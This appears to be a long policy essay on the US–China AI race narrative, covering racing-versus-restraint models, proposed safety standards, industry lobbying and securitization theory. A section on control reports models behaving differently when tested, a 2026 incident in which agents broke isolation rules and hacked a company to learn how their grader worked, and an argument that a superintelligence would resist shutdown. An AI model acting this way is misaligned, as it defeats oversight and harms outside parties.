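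This is the most original part of their paper, though it depends on governments being as well informed and calculating as its premises require. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also object to racing but doubt that such an attack is likely. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless activity. They think a government might take the risk if its rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Until then, the leading country might well keep its lead without being attacked.

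Katzke and Futerman call the choice between racing and restraint a trust dilemma. In their illustration, two states that both cooperate get 10 each. If one races alone, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. If both race, they get 1 each. (The printed table has the 2 and the 0 reversed, unless it lists the column player's score first.) A state that expects cooperation does best to cooperate, and one that expects a race does best to race. A prisoner's dilemma is worse, because a state does best to race even when it is sure the other will not. In a trust dilemma, good enough monitoring can solve the problem, since neither state gains by racing if the other cooperates.

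The payoffs in the previous example produce a trust dilemma at 0.90 and 0.85 and a prisoner's dilemma at 0.95 and 0.90. Katzke and Futerman assume extreme dangers, so they get a trust dilemma. Someone who thinks a lone racer has a better than ten in eleven chance of keeping control gets a prisoner's dilemma, in which monitoring alone would not remove the temptation to cheat.

One of their examples shows how easily a government could persuade itself to race. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and believes it has a 90 percent chance of controlling it. It also believes that if it stops, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than losing control. It goes ahead because it prefers a 10 percent risk of losing control to a 20 percent risk of Chinese dominance, although it is gambling with everyone's lives. An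 agreement that brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 percent would reverse the decision, so the choice depends largely on whether such an agreement is possible.

Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, and therefore easy to monitor. That looks doubtful now that the companies closest to AGI build their commercial products and their most advanced systems with the same models and data centres. Their argument also applies only to people who expect superintelligence to give a decisive advantage. A government that only wants to avoid being nine months behind in cyberattack has not accepted that premise. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a country can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

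### How costly lost control has to be

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the preprint that The New Indian Express's columnist used against Amodei's plan, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) quantify the choice between racing and restraint. They ask how large the harm from losing control must be, relative to the benefit of winning, before a self-interested state prefers to pause. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with Tegmark's Future of Life Institute.

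In their model a state that pauses runs no risk of catastrophe if it wins, and one that races runs a 15 percent risk, a figure they base on surveys of experts. Racing also makes a state more likely to get there first. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence, their formulas give these results:

- If losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race.
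- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause.
- Above about 8.9 times, each will pause whatever the other does.

Anyone who thinks that human extinction is more than nine times as bad as global supremacy is good should therefore pause unilaterally. Greater uncertainty about the technology also favours pausing, because it makes a sprint less likely to decide the contest. Doubling the model's measure of uncertainty lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2.

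The result depends on some generous assumptions. In the model, pausing makes superintelligence perfectly safe, and the state that pauses can still win. A real pause might end with the problem of control unsolved. The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker, although the paper acknowledges that American politicians have to win elections. In practice, the outcome depends on how bad leaders think a loss of control would be, and the paper says that concern is rising. It cites an open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, President Biden's executive order on AI safety and the declaration signed by 28 countries at Britain's 2023 summit. Most of this predates the second Trump administration and its reluctance to regulate AI.

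### If the alternative is a permanent dictatorship

In the worked example, the United States loses only 50 points if China wins but 1,000 if control is lost. Many supporters of an American lead would reject that ratio because they fear a dictatorship that nobody could overthrow. A commenter on *The Hopium Wars* thought this was the real difference between Tegmark and Amodei. The commenter guessed that Amodei put the chance of such a dictatorship at 50 to 75 percent unless someone acts to prevent it, and the chance of catastrophe from AI at 5 to 25 percent.

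Another commenter pointed out that the two dangers are linked. A human dictator can use AGI to rule forever only if people control it, so the chance of permanent dictatorship is the chance of control multiplied by the chance of dictatorship given control. Two people can therefore agree on the chance of dictatorship given control and still disagree about which danger is greater. If both put that chance at 60 percent, someone who thinks control is 90 percent likely sees a 54 percent chance of dictatorship and a 10 percent chance of losing control. Someone who thinks control is 20 percent likely sees a 12 percent chance of dictatorship and an 80 percent chance of losing control.

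But the fear of dictatorship changes the payoffs. Suppose a Chinese victory is as bad as losing control, with a payoff of −1,000. If China is going to race, holding back then yields −1,000 for certain. Racing yields 550*q₁* − 1,000, which is better as long as there is any chance of control, however much the race harms safety. With these values, Tegmark cannot persuade the United States to hold back while China races.

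But a mutual race now yields −450 even with perfect control, because the United States would lose it half the time. Mutual restraint still yields zero. The more an American government fears a Chinese victory, the more it should want an agreement that keeps both countries from racing.

Tegmark's reply to the commenter relies on such restraint. He wrote that even someone who thinks dictatorship is much more likely than extinction would be crazy to build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it. In his view, both countries could keep improving AI they can control, and nuclear deterrence would keep either from trying to conquer the other. This is reasonable if both countries hold back, but it leaves an American president without a response if China does not.

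Katzke and Futerman cite the physicist Arthur Compton, who said he would rather accept Nazi slavery than run the risk that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere and end mankind. They call his position extreme and do not rely on it. But they argue that an American victory could itself end in tyranny, because a fast, secret project would give the public little chance to set limits on the few people in charge. The value of victory in the example may therefore be well below 100.

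### Tool AI under safety standards

Tegmark proposes to go "full steam ahead" with what he calls tool AI, meaning AI that people can control and use to achieve specific goals. He thinks it can provide most of what people hope for from AGI, such as new medicines, fewer road deaths, cheaper clean energy and better weapons. He is willing to wait a couple of decades for AGI if making it safe takes that long.

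Governments would use safety standards to decide what counts as a tool, as they do with drugs and aircraft. Low-risk AI would face few rules or none. The developer of an AGI would have to prove that it met a numerical safety guarantee. Tegmark cites the standards for jet engines, which allow at most a 0.0001 percent risk of failure per hour, and for nuclear reactors, which allow at most a 0.0001 percent risk of meltdown per year. Because an uncontrolled AGI could do harm before anyone sold it, the rules would cover development as well as sale, as they do for research that could start a pandemic. Companies would then have a strong incentive to solve the control problem, since whoever solved it would make large profits.

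He expects every country to adopt such standards for its own benefit, as the United States did when it started testing drugs. Later the United States and China could align their rules and press the rest of the world to follow.

The comparison with drugs is incomplete because a country that approves a dangerous drug mostly harms its own citizens, and its rivals gain no military advantage from being more careful. An uncontrolled AGI would harm everyone wherever it was built, and a controlled one might help its owner at everyone else's expense. Self-interest alone would lead both governments to adopt Tegmark's standards only if they believed, as he does, that the builder of AGI would probably lose control of it. A government that put the chance of control at 95 percent would be tempted to let its companies continue building it.

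Tegmark's readers had other objections. One complained that "tool AI" usually means AI that does nothing on its own initiative. Tegmark's definition covers any AI that people can control, so in this reader's view his advice amounts to "build AI safely" without saying how. Another warned that a perfectly obedient assistant could still write the program for a dangerous AGI if asked. Tegmark agreed that sensible standards would ban unrestricted assistants. A third asked how to classify o1, then a new OpenAI model that could reason through problems step by step. Nobody could give a numerical safety guarantee for it, so strict standards might have banned it, and if governments made an exception, the standards would mean little.

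This objection has become stronger because companies now sell agents that are far more capable than o1 and work on their own for long stretches. Tegmark's rule against releasing systems without a guarantee would be clear enough, but it would now mean taking profitable products off the market.

### What the AI systems of 2026 show about control

Tegmark claimed that leading AI experts agree there is no way to predict or control AGI, and that selling it as good for national security goes against a scientific consensus. His evidence was a one-sentence statement from 2023 that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed along with hundreds of researchers. According to Roussel and colleagues, the signatories called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A person can sign that and still expect to control AGI, as the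 company heads evidently did.

Surveys show more division than Tegmark suggests. Rendall and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, 40 percent of the AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Roussel and colleagues cite the same body of research, in which between 38 and 51 percent of researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. These figures are guesses about a technology that does not exist, not measurements. Still, 10 percent is about four times the risk at which a mutual race stops being worthwhile in the example, so one can oppose the race without sharing Tegmark's near certainty that control will fail.

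Rendall and colleagues explain why training does not settle the question. In reinforcement learning, developers reward an AI system for behaviour they like, but the reward only stands in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Even when a system behaves well, developers do not know why, because many different goals would produce the same behaviour in training. The differences between these goals may appear only in situations that training did not cover.

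Testing helps less with this than it should, because advanced models can often detect that they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result. As evidence, Rendall and colleagues cite OpenAI's own safety assessment of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, among other work. This is a problem for anyone who wants to give AI a failure rate like a jet engine's, since an engine runs the same way whether or not it is being inspected.

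Cases also occurred outside the laboratory in the summer of 2026. Rendall and colleagues point to reports by OpenAI, METR and Britain's AI Security Institute as evidence that AI systems knowingly break the rules meant to constrain them when doing so helps them earn rewards. In the best-known case, several hundred AI agents cooperated to break into the company Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another. METR investigated and judged that their main purpose was to find out how the program grading them worked.

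OpenAI temporarily lost control of these agents. Its instructions and technical barriers failed, and it took about a week after the attack to work out that its own agents were probably responsible. In 2024, one of Tegmark's commenters discounted several famous examples of deceptive AI because the developers had not tried to prevent deception, or had only been testing whether a model could deceive. That objection does not apply to the 2026 case, because the agents broke rules they had been given.

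According to METR, the agents were seeking information about their own test, not power over people, so the attack should not be read as a small-scale rehearsal of an AI takeover. OpenAI contained the agents once it knew what had happened and later paused some of its training, so competition had not removed all room for caution. Some of the causes are ordinary engineering faults that a company can fix. A more capable system might also better understand what people want from it.

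A more capable system might equally hide its misconduct better, or resist when people try to stop it. Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would have reason to avoid being switched off whatever its goals, since it could achieve almost none of them afterwards. It could copy itself to other computers or talk people into leaving it on. They think the only chance to stop such a system would come before it became superintelligent. The agents of 2026 provide no test of this reasoning, because people could still switch them all off.

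The incidents are good evidence that the leading companies cannot yet keep their agents reliably within set limits. They should lower anyone's estimate of the chance of controlling an AGI built in the next year or two with similar methods. Few of the people who want to race could honestly claim the 97.6 percent that the example requires. The incidents are much weaker evidence about an AGI built after ten more years of research. In his November statement, Tegmark calls the intelligence that would emerge from a race "inherently uncontrollable", but nothing that happened in 2026 supports a claim that strong. In *The Hopium Wars* he takes the more defensible position that companies might solve the problem and profit from it.

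### The accusation of fraud

In the November statement, Tegmark also accused the Commission of "committing scientific fraud by suggesting AGI is almost certainly controllable". The USCC's recommendation contains no such claim. The commissioners wrote of "acquiring" an AGI capability and presumably expected it to be usable, so Tegmark can fairly say that they took control for granted. But scientific fraud means inventing evidence or knowingly misrepresenting it, and the recommendation presents no evidence about control.

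He also found "technical confusions" in the report and suspected that AI experts had contributed little. The confusions are real, as the muddled definition of AGI shows. He is only partly right about the experts, because the commissioners say their technology chapter draws on expert consultations and a February 2024 hearing, although the hearing was about competition with China. Both complaints make fraud less likely. A commission that lacked technical advice may not have known how uncertain control is, in which case it could not have knowingly misrepresented it.

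Tegmark's main charge has the same difficulty. He thinks the Commission's deeper motive is "the false hope" that AGI will give power to whoever builds it. People believe their false hopes, so if the commissioners wanted AGI for the sake of American power, they must have expected to control it. That would make them wrong about the technology but honest about their aims. They also did not hide those aims, since they wrote openly about the balance of power.

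He had been more careful the month before. In *The Hopium Wars* he wrote that whether people argue for rapid scaling out of a self-serving wish to avoid regulation "deserves a separate analysis", adding only that the tobacco and oil industries had also come up with creative arguments against regulation. His case against racing is stronger without claims about motives, because if control is as unlikely as he thinks, a race is a disaster even when everyone in it means well.

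Axios asked Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had put the idea to his colleagues, how the commissioners had taken loss of control into account and whether he thought the danger was real. He replied, "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week," then said there were "definitely risks along the way" that people would have to confront. He did not claim that AGI was almost certainly controllable, but he also did not say what the commissioners had done about the danger. He was worried about being surprised by China, and had told his colleagues to assume that it might be further ahead than anyone thought and not to count on the intelligence agencies to warn them. He seems to have thought a good deal about a Chinese AGI and very little about an AGI that neither government could control.

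## The charge that the race narrative serves companies and the state

Kuiken answered a question about control by bringing up China. The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group that studies the power of technology companies, argues that the largest AI companies gain when talk of AGI and a Chinese rival settles an argument. Other critics add that officials gain too, and a few say that neither group believes its own warnings about China. The evidence that companies gain is fairly good, but the evidence that they are pretending is much weaker. Their quarrel over selling chips to China further undercuts the idea of a single hidden interest.

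### An argument to end all other arguments

The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so vague and grand that it takes priority over everything else. Its example is Eric Schmidt, who dismissed the climate impact of data centres by saying that people are not set up to coordinate on climate change. By that reasoning, it is best to build more data centres and let AGI find the answer. The institute says nobody asks promoters of AGI to show how it would solve the problem, as promoters of earlier technical fixes had to do for their products.

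Companies can also redefine AGI to suit a contract. The institute cites a press report that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. Talk of AGI makes its arrival look inevitable by suggesting that if one company doesn't build it, another will. A government that believes this has an excuse not to regulate the industry.

Rivalry with China makes the excuse stronger. In its chapter on the arms race, the AI Now Institute argues that companies benefit when economic and security aims merge. Their own government supports them, and other governments may too, for fear of falling behind. Anyone who asks for accountability seems to be harming the country. The companies also become "not just too big, but too strategically important, to fail", like the banks that governments rescued in 2008 because their collapse would have damaged the whole economy.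 A company that expects a rescue can take risks it would otherwise avoid.

The institute traces much of the growth in state support to the Biden administration, which wanted the government to adopt AI widely and the industry to expand, and attached a few conditions. Trump dropped those conditions in January 2025 and made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) also points to Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre initiative that technology companies backed and Trump endorsed. Its promoters justified the expense by the need to stay competitive. In Europe, the European Commission has a €20 billion plan for AI "gigafactories", and President Macron announced about €110 billion in investment pledges for France.

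The institute finds a precedent in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, a programme for general advances in AI. Its backers hoped for new weapons and business opportunities, and feared that Japan would dominate the field. The institute says everyone now regards the programme as a failure. The episode shows that fear of a rival can lead a government to fund a badly defined goal. It is weaker evidence that today's spending will fail, because AI companies now have products that many people pay for.

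### Where these critics part from Tegmark

Tegmark and the AI Now Institute both want governments to restrain AI companies, but they disagree about what the companies are building. Tegmark fears an AGI that nobody can control, while the AI Now Institute thinks companies are selling a myth that hides how shallow their models are.

The institute's doubts about AGI rely heavily on a survey of nearly 500 researchers that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025. Of those researchers, 76 percent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey asked about one route to AGI, and it is old by this field's standards. The institute also dismissed FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as a test of a narrow skill. In September 2026 Epoch AI, the research group that runs FrontierMath, declared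 its hardest tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. The institute could fairly reply that answering closed questions is still far from curing cancer. But "shallow" no longer fits systems that can do this, or agents that can break into a real company.

The institute also believes that people who warn of extinction help the industry they fear. They describe flawed products as all-powerful, which brings the companies attention and customers and encourages Washington to keep such dangerous tools from China. They also narrow the debate to whether AI development should speed up or slow down. That leaves little room for nurses who want a say in how hospitals use AI, or parents who oppose facial recognition in classrooms.

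The history of American chip policy supports part of this. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the people behind the 2022 export controls included Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded two of the research groups that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking, and had also given OpenAI $30 million. Worry about AGI therefore helped produce both the policy of containing China and one of the leading companies in the race.

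But Tegmark asks for standards strict enough to keep profitable products off the market, which an industry would not normally want. His warnings could also be true even if they all made the companies richer. The institute's argument about power doesn't depend on its doubts about AGI, since a company can use a real danger to escape regulation as easily as an imaginary one.

### Cases from 2018 to 2026

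*When the Chips Are Down*, by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, is the most detailed account of how companies have used the race narrative. Liu drew on it for her article in Transformer, which Hashim edits. The four co-authors trace what companies said about China and which policies they wanted at the time, and conclude that the industry used the narrative to pursue chip controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. They also think the narrative misdescribes China's aims. A history like this can show that companies repeatedly made the argument when they stood to benefit from it. It is less good at showing how often the argument worked, because a company may ask for the same policy without mentioning China, or mention China and get nothing.

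In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after a privacy scandal in which Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Although the scandal did not involve China, he told senators that if they restricted American innovation in areas such as facial recognition, the country would fall behind Chinese competitors. Two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square in an attempt to court the Chinese government.

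Opponents of regulation kept using the argument. According to the AI Now Institute, their targets included a federal data protection law, a 2022 package of antitrust reforms and an AI accountability bill. Companies that sell to the military cited the rivalry with China to ask for more spending. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and in those years Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale AI won one worth $249 million.

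In 2024 California's legislators considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website urging Californians to oppose the bill on the grounds that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but we can't infer from the timing alone that the campaign persuaded him.

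The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang told the new president in a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* that "America Must Win the AI War". A code on the page linked to a five-point plan. One can want to win and still fear a crash programme, but the slogan left out the danger of sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Wang co-wrote that year, stressed that danger.

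OpenAI's 2025 submission on Trump's AI Action Plan, the most revealing of these documents, mentions China more than 30 times and connects every proposal to it, from faster data-centre construction to looser copyright rules on training data. OpenAI had raised the theme as early as 2017, when Altman told intelligence officials about a Chinese AGI project.

Companies and investors have since taken the argument into elections. Meta funds the American Edge Project, which runs advertisements saying that America is in an AI race with China and must protect its lead. Meta has also set up two super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched another, Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry and to oppose policies that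 would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

### The executive order Trump postponed

On 21 May 2026 Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI a few hours before it was due. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Binkley 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*). If that was his real reason, the race narrative helped delay the order.

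The draft order was mild. Companies would have voluntarily given the government their most capable models between 14 and 90 days before release so that agencies could look for cybersecurity risks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026), which cited *The New York Times*. Officials had drafted it partly because they worried about the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, but a different security concern held it up.

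The delay may also have had a more ordinary reason. Exame's *O que explica Trump adiar ordem executiva sobre escrutínio de novas IAs* (2026), a Brazilian report drawing on Politico, cites four people who connected it to the absence of chief executives, including Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg. Officials had also consulted OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the draft. *川普延後簽署AI行政命令 美中競爭與監管取捨浮現* (劉, 2026), a Taiwanese report citing Reuters, says the industry's supporters feared that the order would reduce profits by slowing releases or forcing companies to change their models. That gives companies a motive to object, but none of these accounts reports that a company asked Trump to stop the order.

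The delay lasted less than two weeks. By 2 June Trump had issued an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days with a model before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. The order is voluntary and does not let the government block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Trump's worry about China may explain why the maximum review period fell from 90 days to 30, but so may ordinary bargaining over a draft. The episode is good evidence that a president can use the race narrative against a modest safety measure, but poor evidence that companies prompted him to do so. It also shows that the narrative does not always hold up such measures for long.

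### How fear of a rival weakens oversight

The race narrative can weaken oversight without any private pressure. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight, describes how industry witnesses linked American values with leaving AI development alone. Altman did so by talking about small businesses, and several senators then made the same link. Speakers also warned against copying China's state-driven regulation, which made regulation itself sound Chinese. But if regulation puts a country behind in the race, censorship rules should hold China back too.

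The legal scholar Gilad Abiri named this kind of politics in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which collects examples from both parties. At a hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China in the AI race, the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China", and Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Biden had called for both safeguards and American leadership in his farewell address.

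Suppose the United States and China each require a safety test that delays every new model by two months. If the United States drops the test, it gains two months on China. If China then drops its test too, it regains the two months. The gap is the same as at the start, but neither country tests its models. Rendall and colleagues warn that this can happen even if China is not racing now, because the race narrative might convince its leaders that they have to. This process doesn't require anyone to lie, so it supports the effect claim better than the motive claim.

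Companies also fight rules where China is not the main argument. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of regulatory capture, meaning regulation shaped to serve the companies it is meant to restrain. They drew up a list of 27 patterns of capture from earlier research and media reports, then applied it to 100 articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases that fitted a pattern.

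The most common kind of case was "narrative capture", in which people portrayed regulation as unnecessary or excessive, mainly by saying that it stifles innovation. Also common was "elusion of law", in which companies broke antitrust, privacy, copyright or labour laws, or stretched their meaning. The total is hard to interpret, because the researchers chose moments when lobbying was likely to be intense and counted what journalists had written about. It does not show how often lobbying succeeded. Complaints about red tape were the most common, and China was less prominent, perhaps because all the events took place outside the United States. It seems likely that American companies would oppose many of the same rules even if China had no AI industry, and that China gives them a better argument for doing so.

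Companies did not invent the rivalry alone. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, He and Heeks's review of the academic and policy literature, found that state actors and pundits were largely driving the narrative. It helps officials justify bigger defence budgets and defend data centres that many voters dislike. People also move between industry and government. Helberg of Palantir now has a senior post at the State Department, and the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, used to work for Scale AI.

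A government that treats a company as a strategic asset will also expect more from it. In February 2026, Anthropic insisted that a military contract rule out mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. According to Exame, the government broke with the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label it a supply risk, which could have forced other military suppliers to cut ties with it. Security talk does bring companies protection, as the AI Now Institute argues, but it can also reduce their independence.

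### Benefit and pretence

Some critics accuse the industry and the White House of inventing the China threat. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, an opinion piece, calls it "nothing more than a performative manipulation". It argues that leaders need a justification for AI because it is unpopular, and cites a Gallup poll in which 71 percent of Americans opposed data centres in their area. It also questions why Trump and Xi did so little about AI at their recent summit if the survival of Western civilisation was at stake. But rivals who truly fear each other often fail to reach agreements, so a disappointing summit is weak evidence that the fear is insincere.

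The argument from benefit is weakened by the fact that sincere and insincere people often say the same things. Suppose someone thinks OpenAI is equally likely to believe in the Chinese threat or to be pretending, and that a believer would mention China in a policy submission 80 percent of the time and a pretender 95 percent of the time. A submission that mentions China should then raise their estimate of the chance of pretence from 50 percent to only about 54 percent. Connecting every request to China is more suspicious. If 20 percent of believers and 60 percent of pretenders would do that, the estimate should rise from 50 percent to 75 percent.

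Most companies probably believe the race narrative in part and pretend in part, though nobody knows the proportions. OpenAI may fear a Chinese lead and also have noticed that this fear helps its case in a dispute over copyright. Leopold Aschenbrenner is a clearer example of someone who benefits from the narrative without pretending to believe it. After publishing *Situational Awareness*, he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, and Transformer puts it at more than $1.5 billion. He profits from the build-out he recommended, but someone who believed his forecasts would have made much the same investments.

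Several critics of the race narrative acknowledge that there are real concerns behind it. Transformer's article describes some advocates as "true believers with legitimate concerns". Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, thinks Washington's strategy rests on an incomplete understanding of China but describes the concerns behind it as genuine.

Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research group GovAI, offers anxiety as an explanation in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Qian kept hearing in Washington that the United States could slow down once it was further ahead, but nobody could say how far would be enough, and the policies implied that a bigger lead was always better. Over the past year, Chinese models consistently tested behind American ones, yet people still described China as catching up or close to winning. Qian thinks they mistake China's ambitions for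 achievements, its resources for useful capabilities, and single examples for the whole country. The fear can then become a "permanent cudgel" against slowing down.

Sincere anxiety explains the behaviour at least as well as pretence does. It is no more comforting, because an anxious official can always find another reason to wait, whereas a liar might drop the argument once it was no longer useful. A useful test would be to ask people who want a longer lead to say in advance how long a lead they would need before accepting limits on American companies.

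Companies' self-interest is still a reason to check what they say. Rendall and colleagues compare the industry's lobbying to past cases in which groups exaggerated foreign threats because they had privileged information and stood to gain from confrontation. AI companies fit that description well, since they know more about frontier models than most legislators do and many of them would benefit if the government thought it was behind.

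### The split over selling chips to China

The people who use the race narrative want opposite policies on chips, which would be surprising if the narrative served one hidden interest. Anthropic wants tight controls on what China can buy, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, calls export controls "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has opposed stronger controls. David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI adviser, thought it better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own.

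The AI Now Institute acknowledges that the arms race, once an advantage for the whole technology industry, has become "a double-edged sword" for some companies because chip controls close off a huge market. Nvidia has responded partly by promoting "sovereign AI", the idea that each country should have its own AI infrastructure, which would require chips. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that American technology businesses had already made as much profit as they could from hardware controls and were looking abroad for more.

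US policy has moved some way towards what chip sellers want. In May 2025 the Commerce Department said it would rescind a Biden rule that limited chip exports to much of the world. In January 2026 it began to consider sales to China of chips up to the class of Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them (*Who Does Withholding Delay?*, 2026). The Trump administration called for stronger enforcement of the remaining controls.

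A rule that keeps Chinese developers short of chips protects Anthropic from competitors but reduces Nvidia's sales, so the race narrative is hard to attribute to a single interest. This doesn't rule out a weaker version of the charge, that many interests use the same language. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America who is quoted in Transformer, calls it an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If she is right, we can learn very little about people's aims from their mentioning China.

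The two camps also disagree about how close AGI is. Many Biden officials thought that it was close and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance, so they tried to deny China chips. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser under Trump, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Someone who believes that will instead see the race as a contest for market share, which America wins when other countries buy American chips and software. Rendall and colleagues take the H200 sales as a sign that Washington is not consistently racing to superintelligence, which seems right, but the sales don't make the officials hypocrites if they never thought superintelligence was near.

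Anthropic and Nvidia each profit from the chip policy they believe in, so their positions don't show whether belief or profit matters more. Cases where people's conclusions go against their funding would be more informative. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which also funded some of the research groups behind the chip controls. Transformer still published an attack on the race narrative, and named the foundation in it. One article proves little about companies, but it is a reminder that people's conclusions can't be predicted from their funding alone.

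The charge is strongest on domestic regulation, where the two camps differ less. Andreessen Horowitz cited China in arguing against a state safety bill, and Trump did the same in arguing against a voluntary review. Even Amodei's plan for a slowdown makes the length of the slowdown depend on China.

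## The charge that security framing crowds out the protection of humanity

Andreessen Horowitz and Trump each had something to gain by bringing up China. A sincere official with nothing to gain could do the same harm if talk of national survival leads a government to look for ways to beat a rival and stop considering measures that would protect everyone. Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, argued that great powers have repeatedly made this mistake, and he included AI among his cases. His work explains how the harm in the effect claim comes about and provides some history to check the claim against.

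### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Sears built on the theory in Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde's *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). As Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains, they kept the traditional view that security is about survival, but applied it to the economy, the environment, society and politics as well as to armies. They also asked how people come to treat something as a matter of life and death, whereas earlier writers had asked which dangers were real. They called this process securitization.

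Securitisation begins when a speaker with some authority announces that something faces a threat to its survival and that only exceptional measures can save it. The thing to be protected, called the "referent object", is usually a state. If an audience, such as voters or legislators, accepts the claim, leaders can break rules that would normally bind them. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* likens the announcement to a promise or a bet, because saying the words changes the situation as well as describing it.

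The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed almost 3,000 people, and the United States responded with wars and mass surveillance. About 42,000 people died on American roads that year, but road safety remained an ordinary political issue. Securitization theory implies only that the size of a danger doesn't determine how a government will treat it, not that terrorism was imaginary. Its founders thought securitization was usually bad and, according to E-International Relations, saw it as a sign that normal politics had failed.

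AGI should be easy to securitize if *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) is right that people resist abstract threats mainly when they have experience to judge them by. Someone who uses a chatbot every day knows how it goes wrong and may doubt that it is a weapon, but nobody has used an AGI. The paper counts American visa limits on Chinese AI researchers as one successful securitization. However, governments that agree AI is a security matter can still respond very differently. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of the United States, the European Union and China, found that Chinese institutions treat AI threats as dangers to social stability and national development, and respond with comprehensive state regulation.

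### Sears on the nation and humanity

Scholars use the term macrosecuritization when the thing to be protected is larger than a state, as "the free world" or socialism might have been during the Cold War. Sears was interested in the case where all of humanity must survive. In the earlier article *Existential Security* (2020), Sears argued that a national-security approach could make threats to humanity's survival worse.

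In the doctoral dissertation he finished shortly before his death in 2023, Sears asked why states so rarely take extraordinary action to protect humankind. The abstract appears in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a tribute on the Effective Altruism Forum. He studied three cases in detail: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942 to 1946), the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention (1968 to 1972), and AI since 2014. He studied seven others more briefly: nuclear proliferation, the ozone hole, nuclear winter, global warming, the campaign to prohibit nuclear weapons, the climate emergency, and the loss of biodiversity.

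In each case Sears looked for a story that the technology itself threatens humanity, so states must restrain themselves together, and a competing story that a rival threatens the nation, so the nation must get ahead. Because no world government can speak for humanity, the great powers decide between the two. Sears thought their choice depended on the stability of the balance of power, the strength of the domestic groups behind each story, and leaders' personal beliefs about the threat. He concluded that macrosecuritization fails when "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat". It had at least partly succeeded for the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear proliferation and biological weapons.

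### The attempt to control the bomb

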